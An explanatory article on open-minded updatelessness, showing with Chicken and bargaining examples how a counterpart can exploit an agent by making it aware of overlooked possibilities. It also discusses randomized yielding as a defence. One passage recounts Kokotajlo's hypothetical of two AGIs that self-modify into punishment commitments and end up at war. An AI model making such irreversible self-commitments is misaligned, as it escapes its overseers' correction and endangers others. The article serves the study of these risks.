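# Adversarial manipulation of an agent's awareness to make it revise its policy

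## What is an open-minded agent, and why would it revise a commitment?

Agents that deal with one another often gain by committing in advance, for instance to a minimum selling price or to a penalty for anyone who breaks a deal. An agent bases its commitment on the possibilities it can think of, and it may later think of one it had missed. If it then revises its commitment, anyone who can influence what it thinks of can also influence what it does. In adversarial manipulation of awareness, a counterpart (another party whose interests partly conflict with the agent's) exploits this influence.

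Economists have modelled games whose players are unaware of part of the game. Decision theorists, some of them working on AI safety, have asked how an agent that sticks to its plans should treat possibilities it overlooked when planning. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) makes the central proposal in the decision-theory work, which is that the agent should follow the plan it would have been right to adopt at the start if it had conceived of everything it conceives of now.

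### Unawareness and uncertainty

Unawareness is not having conceived of a possibility at all, and awareness growth is coming to conceive of it. Macé and colleagues use the example of a board-game rule discovered in mid-game. Suppose someone who learned chess by watching friends has never heard of en passant, the rule that lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares past it. She is uncertain whether her opponent will attack on the left or the right, so she gives each some probability. She is unaware of en passant, so she gives it no probability, not even a low one. Her awareness grows when her opponent makes the capture halfway through the game.

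The possibilities an agent is unaware of can be quite ordinary. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on decisions under limited awareness, count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their examples include early industrialists, who had no notion of a global greenhouse effect, and someone who compares careers by pay and prestige without thinking to consider health. In another example, a tenant deciding whether to keep renting or buy has considered that the landlord might raise the rent or leave it alone, and then realises that he might sell the flat. Steele and Stefánsson call this an expansion because the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones, which she had thought were the only ones. When she then notices that interest rates might rise, she splits the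 possibilities she already had into finer ones, which is a refinement.

Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for learning, cannot handle expansion. Under this rule, an agent that learns E moves its probability for a hypothesis H to P(H and E) / P(E). Suppose the agent is certain of "X or Y", and Z is incompatible with both. Then Z can have at most probability 0. Since P(Z and E) cannot exceed P(Z), Z still has probability 0 after the agent learns any E with positive probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) write in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that, for the standard Bayesian, the probability of a hypothesis formulated later "is and will always remain 0". If X and Y both rule out E, then P(E) is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Conditioning shifts probability within a fixed space of possibilities, whereas awareness growth replaces that space, as Steele and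 Stefánsson describe it in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*.

The obvious fix is to reserve some probability for "none of the above". Sterkenburg and de Heide examine a family of such schemes, due to Wenmackers and Romeijn. In one of them, the agent starts with a catch-all hypothesis that covers everything it has not yet formulated, and each new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all's share. This gives Z a probability above zero. It helps less with choosing a plan, because the catch-all comes with no predictions or payoffs. An agent can set aside five per cent for "something else" and still have no idea how its plans would fare if something else were true. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can even grasp a proposition meaning all the other ways the world might be. A catch-all may make an agent more cautious about committing, but the agent still has to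 decide what to do when it becomes aware of a specific new hypothesis.

### Updatelessness

A policy specifies what an agent should do in every situation it might reach. An updateless agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior (the probabilities it assigned before observing anything), and keeps following it after it learns which situation it is in.

*Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the idea to Wei Dai and motivates it with a puzzle called Counterfactual Mugging. In the usual version, a reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so an updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails. An agent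 that updates on tails refuses, because paying now would only lose it $100. Agents following either of the two most common decision theories also refuse, although they would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

The same reasoning gives an advantage in conflicts such as the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare (drive on) or swerve. Alice is one driver. The other is a predictor, which foresees her policy without error and makes its best reply to it. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making hers. If it swerves and she dares, she gets 0, her best outcome. If it dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10. She will obviously dare if the predictor swerves, so the only open question is what she does if it dares.

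An Alice who updates on seeing the predictor dare will swerve, because swerving gets her −1 and daring gets her −10. The predictor foresees this and dares, so she gets −1. An updateless Alice compares whole policies. A policy of yielding to a daring predictor gets her −1, because the predictor will dare, while a policy of always daring gets her 0, because the predictor will swerve. She therefore adopts the policy of always daring, and against this predictor she never gets the −10.

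According to Macé and colleagues, the policy an agent chooses at time 0 is attractive because it is the best one as judged from that time, and because an agent that keeps to it is harder to exploit. Its weakness is that it relies on the agent's prior. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a critical essay from 2024, grants that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that has a prior and only wants to maximise expected value by it. But the essay argues that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they stay stuck with poor priors and fail to coordinate with one another.

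### The commitment race

An agent could avoid a poor prior by going updateless only after it has thought of everything that matters, but *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why it may not wait. When two drivers play Chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. Each agent learns about the other while making its own choices, and an agent that learns of a rival's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, regardless of which came first in clock time. So each gains by committing while it still knows little, even though together they would gain by thinking longer. Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making a whole batch of commitments at once, so the pressure to commit early is also a pressure to go updateless early.

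Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's). Each thinks about game theory for a little while and then modifies itself to punish heavily anyone who bullies it. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would grant, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would grant. These are two textbook formulas for dividing a gain fairly, and they can give different answers. Years later the systems meet and end up locked in war. Kokotajlo does not say whether either system had considered the other's standard and dismissed it, or had never thought of it. Macé and colleagues worry about the second possibility, that an early AGI might commit to a bargaining policy without having thought of some attitude to fairness that its counterparts hold.

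It is unclear how much weight the race deserves. Kokotajlo labels his claims "weakly held" and is not sure that the problem is a big one. He says that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he could not bind himself. People also disagree about whether open-mindedness ends the race or only moves it elsewhere.

### Closed-minded and open-minded agents

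A closed-minded updateless agent keeps its original policy when its awareness grows. This makes it consistent, but if its prior left out something important, it carries out a bad plan even though it can now see that the plan is bad. Occasionally it cannot carry out the plan at all. The chess player, for example, may have intended a move that a newly discovered rule forbids. Macé and colleagues mention this difficulty but do not think it is serious, since the agent could fall back on the nearest policy it can execute, or be open-minded in just those cases.

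An open-minded agent replaces its prior with an open-minded prior, the one it now thinks it should have held at time 0 had it conceived of everything it conceives of now. It then follows the policy that is best by this prior among those consistent with what it has already done.

This differs from ordinary updating because the open-minded agent reconsiders its choice at time 0 with the new possibility in mind, but without the evidence it has gathered since. A chess player who discovers en passant asks which strategy she should have chosen at the start of the game if she had known the rule but not that her opponent would use it on move twenty.

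The agent kept to its policy because that policy was the best one as judged from time 0. Once it learns that the policy was best only relative to an incomplete list of possibilities, the old ranking gives it little reason to persist. An agent that knows its list is probably incomplete might even prefer, when it commits, to defer to a later self with a fuller list. The argument against revising is that a commitment is weaker if the agent revises it whenever it thinks of something new, and counterparts may notice this and bring new possibilities to its attention.

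### Chicken with two kinds of predictor

Suppose Alice knows from the beginning that there are two kinds of predictor. The normal predictor, described above, foresees her policy and makes its best reply. The crazy predictor dares whatever her policy is. Macé and colleagues use "crazy" loosely, to include a predictor that dares by mistake or because it has wrongly predicted that Alice will swerve. They also say that a more plausible counterpart, in a richer bargaining problem, would be a predictor that has committed itself on grounds of fairness that Alice has not conceived of. Alice cannot tell the types apart before the predictor moves. What revision would mean for her depends on p, the probability she gives the crazy type.

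| Alice's policy | Against the normal predictor (probability 1 − p) | Against the crazy predictor (probability p) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always dare | It swerves, she gets 0 | It dares, they crash, she gets −10 | −10p |
| Yield to a daring predictor | It dares, she gets −1 | It dares, she gets −1 | −1 |

Yielding is better when −1 is greater than −10p, that is, when p exceeds 1/10, the ratio of the loss from yielding (1) to the loss from a crash (10). At p = 0.02, she loses 0.2 on average by always daring and 1 by yielding, so she should dare. At p = 0.3, always daring loses her 3 on average, so she should yield.

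At p = 0.05, the example shows how hard an updateless policy can be to follow. Always daring is worth −0.5, so Alice adopts it. Now suppose that the predictor dares. A normal predictor would have swerved, so this one must be crazy, and Alice can be sure that daring means a crash. She would swerve if she updated, but the updateless Alice dares and gets −10, because a policy that includes swerving at this point is worth −1 by her prior. She evaluates policies using p as it stood at time 0, not her present near-certainty.

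If Alice has never conceived of crazy predictors, her picture of the game lacks the third column of the table, and the policy of always daring seems to her to be worth 0 with no risk. Once the possibility occurs to her, a closed-minded Alice keeps daring. An open-minded Alice does the calculation above, taking p from her open-minded prior, and revises her policy if p is above 1/10.

Nobody has a settled method for finding p. The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, proposed by the economists Karni and Vierø. It keeps the ratios among the agent's old hypotheses, so an agent that thought A twice as likely as B still does afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. Suppose a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she was supposed to be at work, and concludes that they are having an affair.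 If somebody then suggests that the two may be planning his surprise party, he should think an affair less likely relative to plain friendship than he did before. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives two more cases against the rule. In one, a guest hears singing in the shower of a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, thinks each equally likely to be the singer, and then realises that there might be a second tenant. The guest should still think Bob and the landlord equally likely, so "a tenant is singing" becomes more likely than "the landlord is singing". In the other, somebody about to see a fair coin tossed believes that every tails side shows a lion, and then learns that some show Stonehenge. Heads and tails should remain equally likely, so "lion" becomes less likely than heads. Because the two cases have the same formal structure but call for different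 revisions, Mahtani sees no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism that would pick out the right ratio in both. Other approaches set a prior from scratch for each state of awareness, either by the principle of indifference, which gives every hypothesis an equal share, or by giving simpler hypotheses more weight.

Reverse Bayesianism would not help Alice even if it were sound. She had only one hypothesis about the predictor, so there is no ratio to preserve, and the rule does not assign a probability to the new hypothesis. Indifference gives p = 1/2, well above the threshold of 1/10, and always daring is then worth −5. Macé and colleagues offer that probability only as an unrealistic illustration. They suggest that she might instead consider the processes, such as evolutionary ones, that shape the reasoning of the counterparts she could meet. Her estimate could then be above or below 1/10,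 so two open-minded agents with the same payoffs and the same awareness may choose differently, one yielding and the other daring.

A counterpart can influence Alice's policy by manipulating which possibilities she conceives of, without changing the payoffs or disputing any hypothesis she already holds. It can point out a real possibility she had missed, as when a normal predictor gets her to think of crazy predictors and she yields as a result. It can invent a possibility, describing a kind of opponent with no evidence for it except the description, and count on her method of setting priors to give it some weight. It can also withhold a possibility that would make her revise her policy, and it has good reason to do so if it already benefits from that policy. Alice can't easily counter this because she doesn't know what to ask for.

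## How can a counterpart gain by making the agent aware of a possibility?

A normal predictor can benefit from Alice's open-mindedness by daring when she expects it to swerve. Macé and colleagues show this with a version of Chicken in which Alice starts out unaware of crazy predictors. She has committed to always daring and believes any predictor will foresee this and swerve. If she sees the predictor dare anyway, it occurs to her that it might be crazy.

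As before, Alice gets −1 for yielding and −10 for a crash. The normal predictor most prefers to dare while Alice swerves, and it prefers swerving to crashing. It is aware of everything from the start.

### Three histories and two policies

If Alice's awareness were fixed, she could find herself in only two situations, having seen the predictor either swerve or dare. When her awareness can grow, her situation also depends on what she has conceived of, so there are three possible histories:

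- h1: Alice saw the predictor swerve, and she is aware only of normal predictors.
- h2: Alice saw the predictor dare, and she is still aware only of normal predictors.
- h3: Alice saw the predictor dare, and she is now aware of crazy predictors too.

Alice never reaches h2, because in this game a dare always makes her think of crazy predictors. But before the predictor moves, she expects to be at h2 if it dares. She can imagine the dare, but she can't imagine that it would give her an idea she has never had. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, likewise assume for games in general that a player expects to keep seeing the game as she sees it now, even if a later move will change that view.

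A policy for Alice specifies whether she dares (d) or swerves (s) at each of the three histories, so it can be written as three letters. Under both ddd and dds, she dares at h1 and h2, because there she sees the game just as she did when she committed to always daring. At h3, where crazy predictors have occurred to her, she dares under ddd and swerves under dds.

The normal predictor foresees the whole policy, including the action at h3. Suppose it foresees ddd. If the predictor dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and dare anyway, and they will crash. So the predictor swerves. Alice ends up at h1 with a payoff of 0 and never thinks of crazy predictors.

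Now suppose it foresees dds. If it dares, Alice will reach h3 and swerve, which is the outcome it likes best. It therefore dares, and Alice gets −1.

So only Alice's action at h3 can deter the normal predictor. When she committed, the only response to a dare she could plan was the one at h2, but a dare never leads there. Her threat works only if she would still carry it out after thinking of something she had not considered when she made it.

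The predictor has to know what probability Alice would give to crazy predictors if she thought of them, a question she has never considered. A perfect predictor knows this by assumption, but a fallible one might wrongly expect Alice to yield, in which case daring leads to a crash.

Normal predictors therefore make Alice aware only when this will cause her to swerve. If she would dare at h3, they swerve, and she stays unaware until she meets a crazy one. If she would swerve at h3, every predictor dares, so the first one she meets makes her aware.

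All this assumes that Alice explains the dare in a particular way. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that she might instead think, for instance, that the predictor really swerved and her senses deceived her. She would then have no reason to swerve, and the predictor's plan would fail. Foo and Schipper point out that players who lack the relevant concept may even make up past events to explain how they got where they are. A counterpart that relies on a surprising act therefore has less control over what the agent thinks of than one that can name the possibility, as in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper 2023), where a player's opening move can alert her opponent to an action he had never considered.

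### What an open-minded Alice does at h3

Alice revises because she follows ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness (EA-OMU). Each time an agent's awareness grows, EA-OMU requires it to switch to the policy that is best by its open-minded prior among those consistent with what it has already done. At h3 Alice has not yet moved, so this restriction rules out no policies. If she had already thrown her steering wheel out of the window, she could no longer choose a policy of keeping it and swerving.

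Under that prior, ddd is worth −10p and dds is worth −1, where p is again the probability of the crazy type. Under EA-OMU, Alice therefore swerves at h3 if p is above 1/10 and dares if it is below, which is the same threshold she would have used if she had known about crazy predictors from the beginning.

*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) distinguishes becoming aware of a proposition from learning that it is true. A mathematician who hears of the Riemann hypothesis for the first time may change how he tries to prove things, even though he has not learned whether it is true. Halpern and Piermont treat becoming aware of a proposition by learning that it is true as two updates, first a growth in awareness and then ordinary conditioning on the proposition's truth. Alice makes only the first kind of update when she ranks her policies at h3.

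This makes an open-minded Alice harder to exploit than an agent that updates in the ordinary way, which swerves whenever it sees a dare, however unlikely crazy predictors were to begin with. With p = 0.05, Alice dares at h3. Normal predictors foresee this and swerve, so they can't exploit her. To make her yield, a counterpart has to bring up a possibility that she thinks deserved a probability above 1/10 at time 0.

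If p is 0.2, Alice yields at h3, probably to a normal predictor. Both types dare under dds, so seeing a dare doesn't change the 0.8 chance that she faces a normal one. She can work this out, and she can also see that a normal predictor would have swerved if her policy had been ddd. She still prefers dds, because under ddd she would crash into every crazy predictor she met, and at p = 0.2 she would lose more from those crashes than she does from yielding.

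### When raising awareness counts as exploitation

Macé and colleagues define exploitability as a property of the criterion by which an agent chooses its policies. The agent is exploitable if there is some decision problem, some set of priors and some type of counterpart for which two conditions hold:

1. The counterpart's optimal policy increases the agent's awareness.
2. Against this type of counterpart, the policies that are optimal for the agent after its awareness has grown have strictly lower expected utility than the policies that were optimal before. The agent makes this comparison in its new state of awareness.

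With p = 0.2, both conditions hold for Alice and the normal predictor. Condition 1 holds because the normal predictor's best reply to dds is to dare, which makes Alice aware of crazy predictors. For condition 2, her optimal policy was ddd before her awareness grew. At h3 it is dds, because dds is worth −1 and ddd is now worth −2. But against the normal predictor alone, ddd is worth 0 and dds is worth −1, so Alice does worse against the predictor that caused her to revise.

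A dare from a crazy predictor also makes Alice aware that crazy predictors are possible, but it doesn't exploit her. Against a crazy predictor, ddd is worth −10 and dds is worth −1, so the revision gains her 9 and condition 2 fails. Alice can't tell from a dare which type she faces, so she can't tell whether the predictor is exploiting her or has in effect warned her.

An agent can be exploitable without ever losing anything, because the definition requires the conditions to hold only for some priors. If Alice's p is 0.05, she keeps daring and normal predictors leave her alone. She still counts as exploitable because her criterion would make her yield to them if p were higher.

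### What Alice loses and gains by yielding

Condition 2 concerns only how Alice does against the counterpart that exploits her. Whether she should mind being exploitable also depends on what she gains against other counterparts.

Switching from ddd to dds lowers her payoff against a normal predictor from 0 to −1 and raises it against a crazy predictor from −10 to −1. She meets a normal predictor with probability 1 − p and a crazy one with probability p, so her expected loss is 1 − p and her expected gain is 9p. The net effect is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is zero at p = 1/10.

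| p | Loss to normal predictors (1 − p) | Gain from crashes avoided (9p) | Net effect of yielding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | +4.0 |

At p = 0.2, Alice can expect two of every ten predictors to be crazy. If she always dares, she crashes twice, for a total payoff of −20, whereas if she yields, she makes ten concessions, for a total of −10. Yielding is therefore better at these payoffs, even though eight of the concessions go to normal predictors that would have swerved for a driver committed to ddd.

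The bargain is worst for her when p is just above 1/10. She then loses almost 0.9 per encounter to normal predictors, and the crashes she avoids are worth barely more than that. As p rises, fewer normal predictors take advantage of her and she avoids more crashes.

Whether the normal predictor has harmed Alice depends on what we compare her outcome with. If she had stayed unaware and kept to ddd, she would have got 0 from it instead of −1, and the predictor dared to prevent this. If she had been aware of crazy predictors from the beginning, with the same p of 0.2, she would have chosen to yield and normal predictors would have dared against her anyway, so by that comparison she has lost nothing. Her unawareness did give her an advantage over normal predictors, which is now gone, but it would also have made her lose 10 against every crazy one.

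Macé and colleagues give more weight to the comparison with full awareness. They argue that if Alice endorses her new priors and refuses to follow a policy that is worse under those priors, she must accept that counterparts will sometimes exploit her. She could instead refuse any revision that would make her exploitable, a rule they call unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU), or randomize between daring and swerving.

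The argument for yielding also assumes that p is about right. Suppose Alice's p is 0.2 but only 2 per cent of the predictors she meets are crazy. She yields and gets −1 every time, whereas ddd would have got her −0.2 on average. She thinks the revision has made her better off by 1.0 per encounter, but it has made her worse off by 0.8.

She won't discover the mistake by watching what predictors do, either. Once her policy is to yield, both types dare, so she sees the same behavior whether crazy predictors are rare or common. She would have to learn how common they are some other way, such as by studying where her counterparts come from or how they treat other drivers.

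### Why the predictor needs no lie

The normal predictor gets Alice to yield without asserting anything false. It makes a move that the game allows, which brings to mind a possibility that is real and that she would have wanted to consider when she committed. It doesn't have to convince her that it is crazy. At p = 0.2, she yields even though she thinks it is four times as likely to be normal as crazy.

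The predictor's honesty would therefore not be enough to protect her. Understanding the scheme would not help her either, because she has already taken into account that normal predictors dare when they foresee dds. She yields even though she knows that most of the predictors she yields to are taking advantage of her.

Alice can't undo the predictor's move by becoming unaware again. Game theorists usually assume perfect recall, which means that players remember what they knew and did earlier in the game. Foo and Schipper explain that in games with unawareness, perfect recall must also mean that players stay aware of actions they were once able to consider. This is an assumption of the models, and real people do forget things, but an agent can't forget a possibility just by deciding that it would be better off unaware of it. At h3 even a closed-minded Alice knows that crazy predictors are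 possible, but she dares because she acts as if she didn't know.

If Alice plays the same game repeatedly, against a new predictor each time, a single dare can therefore have a lasting effect. Once she has adopted dds, she yields to every later normal predictor and avoids a crash with every crazy one. This changes her average payoff per game by 10p − 1, so if p is accurate and above 1/10, she keeps gaining from the idea that the first predictor gave her for its own benefit.

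### A bargaining partner with an unfamiliar idea of fairness

Alice might instead face a bargaining partner committed to a principle of fairness that she has never conceived of. This case has the same structure, and Macé and colleagues find it more plausible than a crazy driver.

Suppose Alice and a partner have to agree on how to divide the proceeds of a joint project, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Alice has committed to accepting no less than half. She expects any partner to prefer the other half to nothing. It has never occurred to her that someone might think the proceeds should be divided in proportion to what each side put in. Her partner put in more than she did and demands the larger share.

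Some partners make this demand because they have committed to proportional division and would rather let the deal collapse than take less. They correspond to the crazy predictor, though they are not irrational. Other partners would have settled for half if they had expected Alice to refuse to give them more. They demand more because they foresee that she will think of proportional division and accept it. These partners correspond to the normal predictor. A collapsed deal corresponds to the crash, and accepting a smaller share corresponds to swerving. Alice should accept if committed partners are common enough that the deals she saves are worth more than what she concedes to the others.

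Before Alice thinks of proportional division, her partner's demand probably looks like a blunder to her. Halpern and Piermont describe how this impression can change. Someone who is confident that he understands a situation sees another person act strangely and concludes that the other is irrational. When he becomes aware of something he had missed, he admits that he did not fully understand the situation and thinks it more likely that the other person has a good reason. In the same way, Alice may stop assuming that her partner has blundered and will back down, and start to think that it might hold out.

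Alice is also likely to assign a higher prior to a principle that sensible people might hold than to a taste for crashing. She is therefore more likely to revise her policy, and if committed partners really are common, the revision saves her more deals. Partners that don't care about the principle can also gain more easily, because they need only make the demand that a committed partner would make.

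In bargaining, though, Alice can ask her partner whether it would really walk away. A partner that would have settled for half must then lie, evade the question or risk losing its advantage. The normal predictor in Chicken never faces that choice, because Alice sees only whether it dares or swerves.

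## Can a policy be both the best plan and safe from this exploitation?

At p = 0.2, an Alice who follows EA-OMU has the best plan by her open-minded prior, and normal predictors exploit her because of it. Macé and colleagues claim that no rule can give an agent both the best plan and safety from this exploitation in every decision problem where awareness grows.

They say the two goals conflict roughly when a counterpart can make the agent aware of a fact that changes its mind about which policy is best, in a way that benefits the counterpart. In these cases, the change of mind hurts the agent in the worlds where the counterpart makes it aware, but is optimal over all possible worlds taken together.

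Chicken fits this description at p = 0.2. The normal predictor's dare leads Alice to yield. Yielding lowers her payoff against normal predictors but is still her best policy over both types. At p = 0.05 she would keep daring, so there would be no conflict.

One such example is enough to establish the claim, because the claim is only that an agent can't always have a policy that is both the best plan and safe from this exploitation. The example doesn't show how often the conflict arises or how much an agent must give up to be safe.

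### Refusing to be exploited

Under unexploitable open-minded updatelessness (UE-OMU), an agent accepts the policies that EA-OMU recommends unless revising would make it exploitable. In that case, it accepts only the policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew. UE-OMU is less rigid than closed-mindedness. For example, the chess player who discovers en passant may change her strategy, because knowing the rule doesn't make her do worse against the opponent who revealed it.

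In Chicken, though, UE-OMU always leads to ddd. If p is below 1/10, EA-OMU also recommends ddd. If p is above 1/10, switching to dds would lead normal predictors to dare, so Alice keeps her old policy. This keeps her safe from normal predictors, but she crashes into every crazy one. At p = 0.2, her average loss is twice what it would be if she yielded.

Only crazy predictors dare against a UE-OMU Alice, so whenever she reaches h3, nobody is trying to exploit her and she is about to crash. Updateless agents sometimes have to carry out threats in situations like this. Alice does so at p = 0.05 while still thinking that the policy was the right one to adopt, but at p = 0.2 she crashes to follow a policy that she now thinks was a mistake from the start.

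Macé and colleagues conclude that UE-OMU "unduly privileges avoiding exploitation" and prefer EA-OMU. A reader objects in the comments on their post that in the usual game of Chicken, any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues reply that an open-minded agent gives up value to exploiters with some probability, but gives up no expected value under the prior it thinks it should have had. They add that EA-OMU gives counterparts an incentive to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to be aware of at the outset.

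The reply about expected value is true by definition, because EA-OMU picks the best policy under Alice's prior. The reply should persuade her if she trusts that prior. In this game, UE-OMU means ignoring p, which helps Alice if she badly overestimates p but hurts her if her estimate is about right.

Macé and colleagues also allow that an EA-OMU agent might want to make itself closed-minded if open-mindedness takes too much computation, or if it expects to end up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. A closed-minded policy might also be easier for other agents to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

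### Yielding at random

So far, each of Alice's policies has specified one action at each history. She could instead choose randomly whether to yield at h3. The following calculation extends Macé and colleagues' example but is not theirs.

It assumes the normal predictor's payoffs mirror Alice's. The predictor gets 0 if it dares and she swerves, −1 if it swerves and she dares, and −10 if they crash. The predictor foresees the probability q that she will swerve, but not the outcome of her draw.

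If the normal predictor dares, it crashes with probability 1 − q, so its expected payoff is −10(1 − q). If it swerves, it gets −1. Daring is therefore better for it only if q is above 0.9. If Alice yields with probability slightly below 0.9, normal predictors swerve and she gets 0 from them.

Crazy predictors dare no matter what she does. With q just under 0.9, she yields to about nine in ten of them, losing 1 each time, and crashes into the tenth, losing 10. Her average loss per crazy predictor is about 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, so her policy is worth about −1.9p overall. A lower q would only cause more crashes. With q above 0.9, normal predictors would dare too, and her best choice would be to always yield (q = 1), which is worth −1.

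| p | Never yield (−10p) | Yield with probability just under 0.9 (about −1.9p) | Always yield (−1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.095 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −0.38 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | −0.95 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −6 | −1.14 | −1 |

At p = 0.2, the randomized policy gets Alice −0.38, well above both −1 and −2, and the normal predictor no longer gains by daring. The best plan therefore doesn't conflict with safety. Alice does better by randomizing than by always daring at any p above zero, so the earlier threshold of 1/10 doesn't matter when she can randomize.

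The threshold is now 10/19, or about 0.53, where −1.9p equals −1. If p is higher, always yielding is best again, normal predictors dare, and the conflict returns. Macé and colleagues' claim still holds because it is about what an agent can have in general, but the conflict now arises only if Alice thinks more than half of predictors are crazy.

Safety also reduces Alice's payoff much less than before. At p = 0.6, a UE-OMU Alice who can only fall back on ddd gets −6, which is 5 worse than always yielding. If she fell back on the randomized policy, she would be only 0.14 worse off, and 0.9 worse off even if every predictor were crazy.

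Alice therefore depends much less on her estimate of p, which was the weak point of EA-OMU. If she thinks p is 0.2 and it is really 0.02, the randomized policy gets her about −0.04 on average, still better than either alternative. She only has to judge whether p is above or below 10/19. If she randomizes when she should have yielded, she loses at most 0.9.

Alice could even have adopted the policy at time 0, before she had heard of crazy predictors. Against a normal predictor, yielding to a dare with probability 0.89 has the same payoff as never yielding, because the predictor swerves in both cases. So if she suspected that she had missed something, she could have chosen to randomize without expecting a lower payoff. If she then turned out to be closed-minded, she would get about −2 from a crazy predictor instead of −10.

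She does need to know how much the predictor loses in a crash. If it loses only 5, it does better by daring whenever q is above 0.8. An Alice who yields with probability 0.89 is then dared by everyone and gets about −2 on average, twice the loss from yielding. Yielding too rarely does less harm. If she yields with probability 0.8 when she could have gone almost to 0.9, her policy at p = 0.2 is worth −0.56 instead of −0.38. So if she is unsure about the predictor's payoffs, she should yield somewhat less often than her best guess about them would allow.

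### If the predictor foresees the draw

The normal predictor swerves because it doesn't know whether Alice will dare this time. If it can foresee the outcome of her draw, it dares when she is about to yield and swerves when she is about to dare. Alice then gets −1 against normal predictors when she yields and 0 when she dares, and her policy is worth −q − 10p(1 − q). This is an average of the values of always yielding and never yielding, weighted by q, so it can never beat the better of the two. At p = 0.2 and q = 0.9, it is −1.1. The threshold is again 1/10, and the original conflict remains.

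This distinction applies generally to games where one side commits first. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) gives an example in which a player who commits to a definite action gets at most 2. If she instead commits to playing one action with probability 0.49 and the other with probability 0.51, she gets 2.49, because her opponent knows only the probabilities when he responds. But if she first draws an action at random and then commits to it, her opponent sees the action before he responds, so she again gets at most 2. Conitzer concludes that she has no reason to make the draw.

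Alice can still gain from randomizing if the predictor sometimes fails to foresee her draw. Suppose it foresees the draw half the time and otherwise knows only q. At p = 0.2, with q just under 0.9, her policy is worth the average of −1.1 and −0.38, or −0.74, which is better than always yielding. She loses this advantage once the predictor foresees more than about 86 per cent of her draws. A predictor that can foresee Alice's whole policy could probably also foresee the result of any calculation she used in place of a coin toss, so she would want a physical source of randomness that it can't model.

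### Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game

The same idea appears in work on bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers a split of $10, and if the Responder refuses it, neither gets anything. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) asks what a Responder should do if the Proposer can foresee her policy. She will get low offers if she accepts everything, but if she refuses anything below the $5 she considers fair, she gets nothing from a Proposer who honestly believes her fair share is $4.99.

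Yudkowsky suggests that the Responder accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the Proposer doesn't gain by making them. She accepts any offer of $5 or more, and a lower offer of x dollars with probability (5/(10 − x))^1.01. An offer of $4 then has about an 83 per cent chance of being accepted. The Proposer, who would keep $6, can expect about $4.98, slightly less than the $5 he would get from a fair offer, and the Responder can expect about $3.32. The exponent is slightly above 1 because at exactly 1 the Proposer could expect $5 from any unfair offer and would have no reason to prefer a fair one.

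In Chicken, a dare corresponds to an unfair offer, and a crash to a refusal. At Alice's limit of 0.9, the predictor gains no more by daring than by swerving, just as the Proposer gains no more from an unfair offer than from a fair one at the Responder's 83 per cent.

The policy also works with the bargaining partner who believes in proportional division. Suppose he and Alice are dividing $10 and he demands $6. One partner in five is committed to the principle, and the rest would settle for half. If Alice always refuses the demand, she gets $5 from four partners in five, or $4 on average. If she always accepts, everyone demands $6 and she again gets $4. If she accepts just under five times in six, the uncommitted partners offer her half, she still reaches a deal with most of the committed ones, and she averages about $4.67. As in Chicken, the advantage disappears when committed partners are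 common enough. If they make up more than 60 per cent of partners, she does better by always accepting.

How often Alice has to refuse depends on how much a refusal hurts her counterpart. A crash is so bad for the predictor that a one-in-ten chance of it is enough to deter it. Refusal has to be far more common in the case Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, because there it only leaves things as they were. A proposer picks one policy from several that only he can see, and a responder who may be unable to evaluate it decides whether to approve it. In their main example, the proposer has eight policies and the responder can evaluate his choice a quarter of the time. When she can't, she approves with a probability of only about 17 per cent. About 84 per cent of his proposals would benefit both sides, but she approves only 34 per cent of all proposals.

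Ali and colleagues find that the responder has to randomize even without a prior commitment. If she always approved, the proposer would pick policies that suited only him too often for approval to be wise. If she never approved without evaluating, he would have no reason to pick such policies, and she would do better to approve. Random refusal can therefore deter a better-informed counterpart, but if a refusal does him little harm, she has to turn down many offers she would have been glad to accept.

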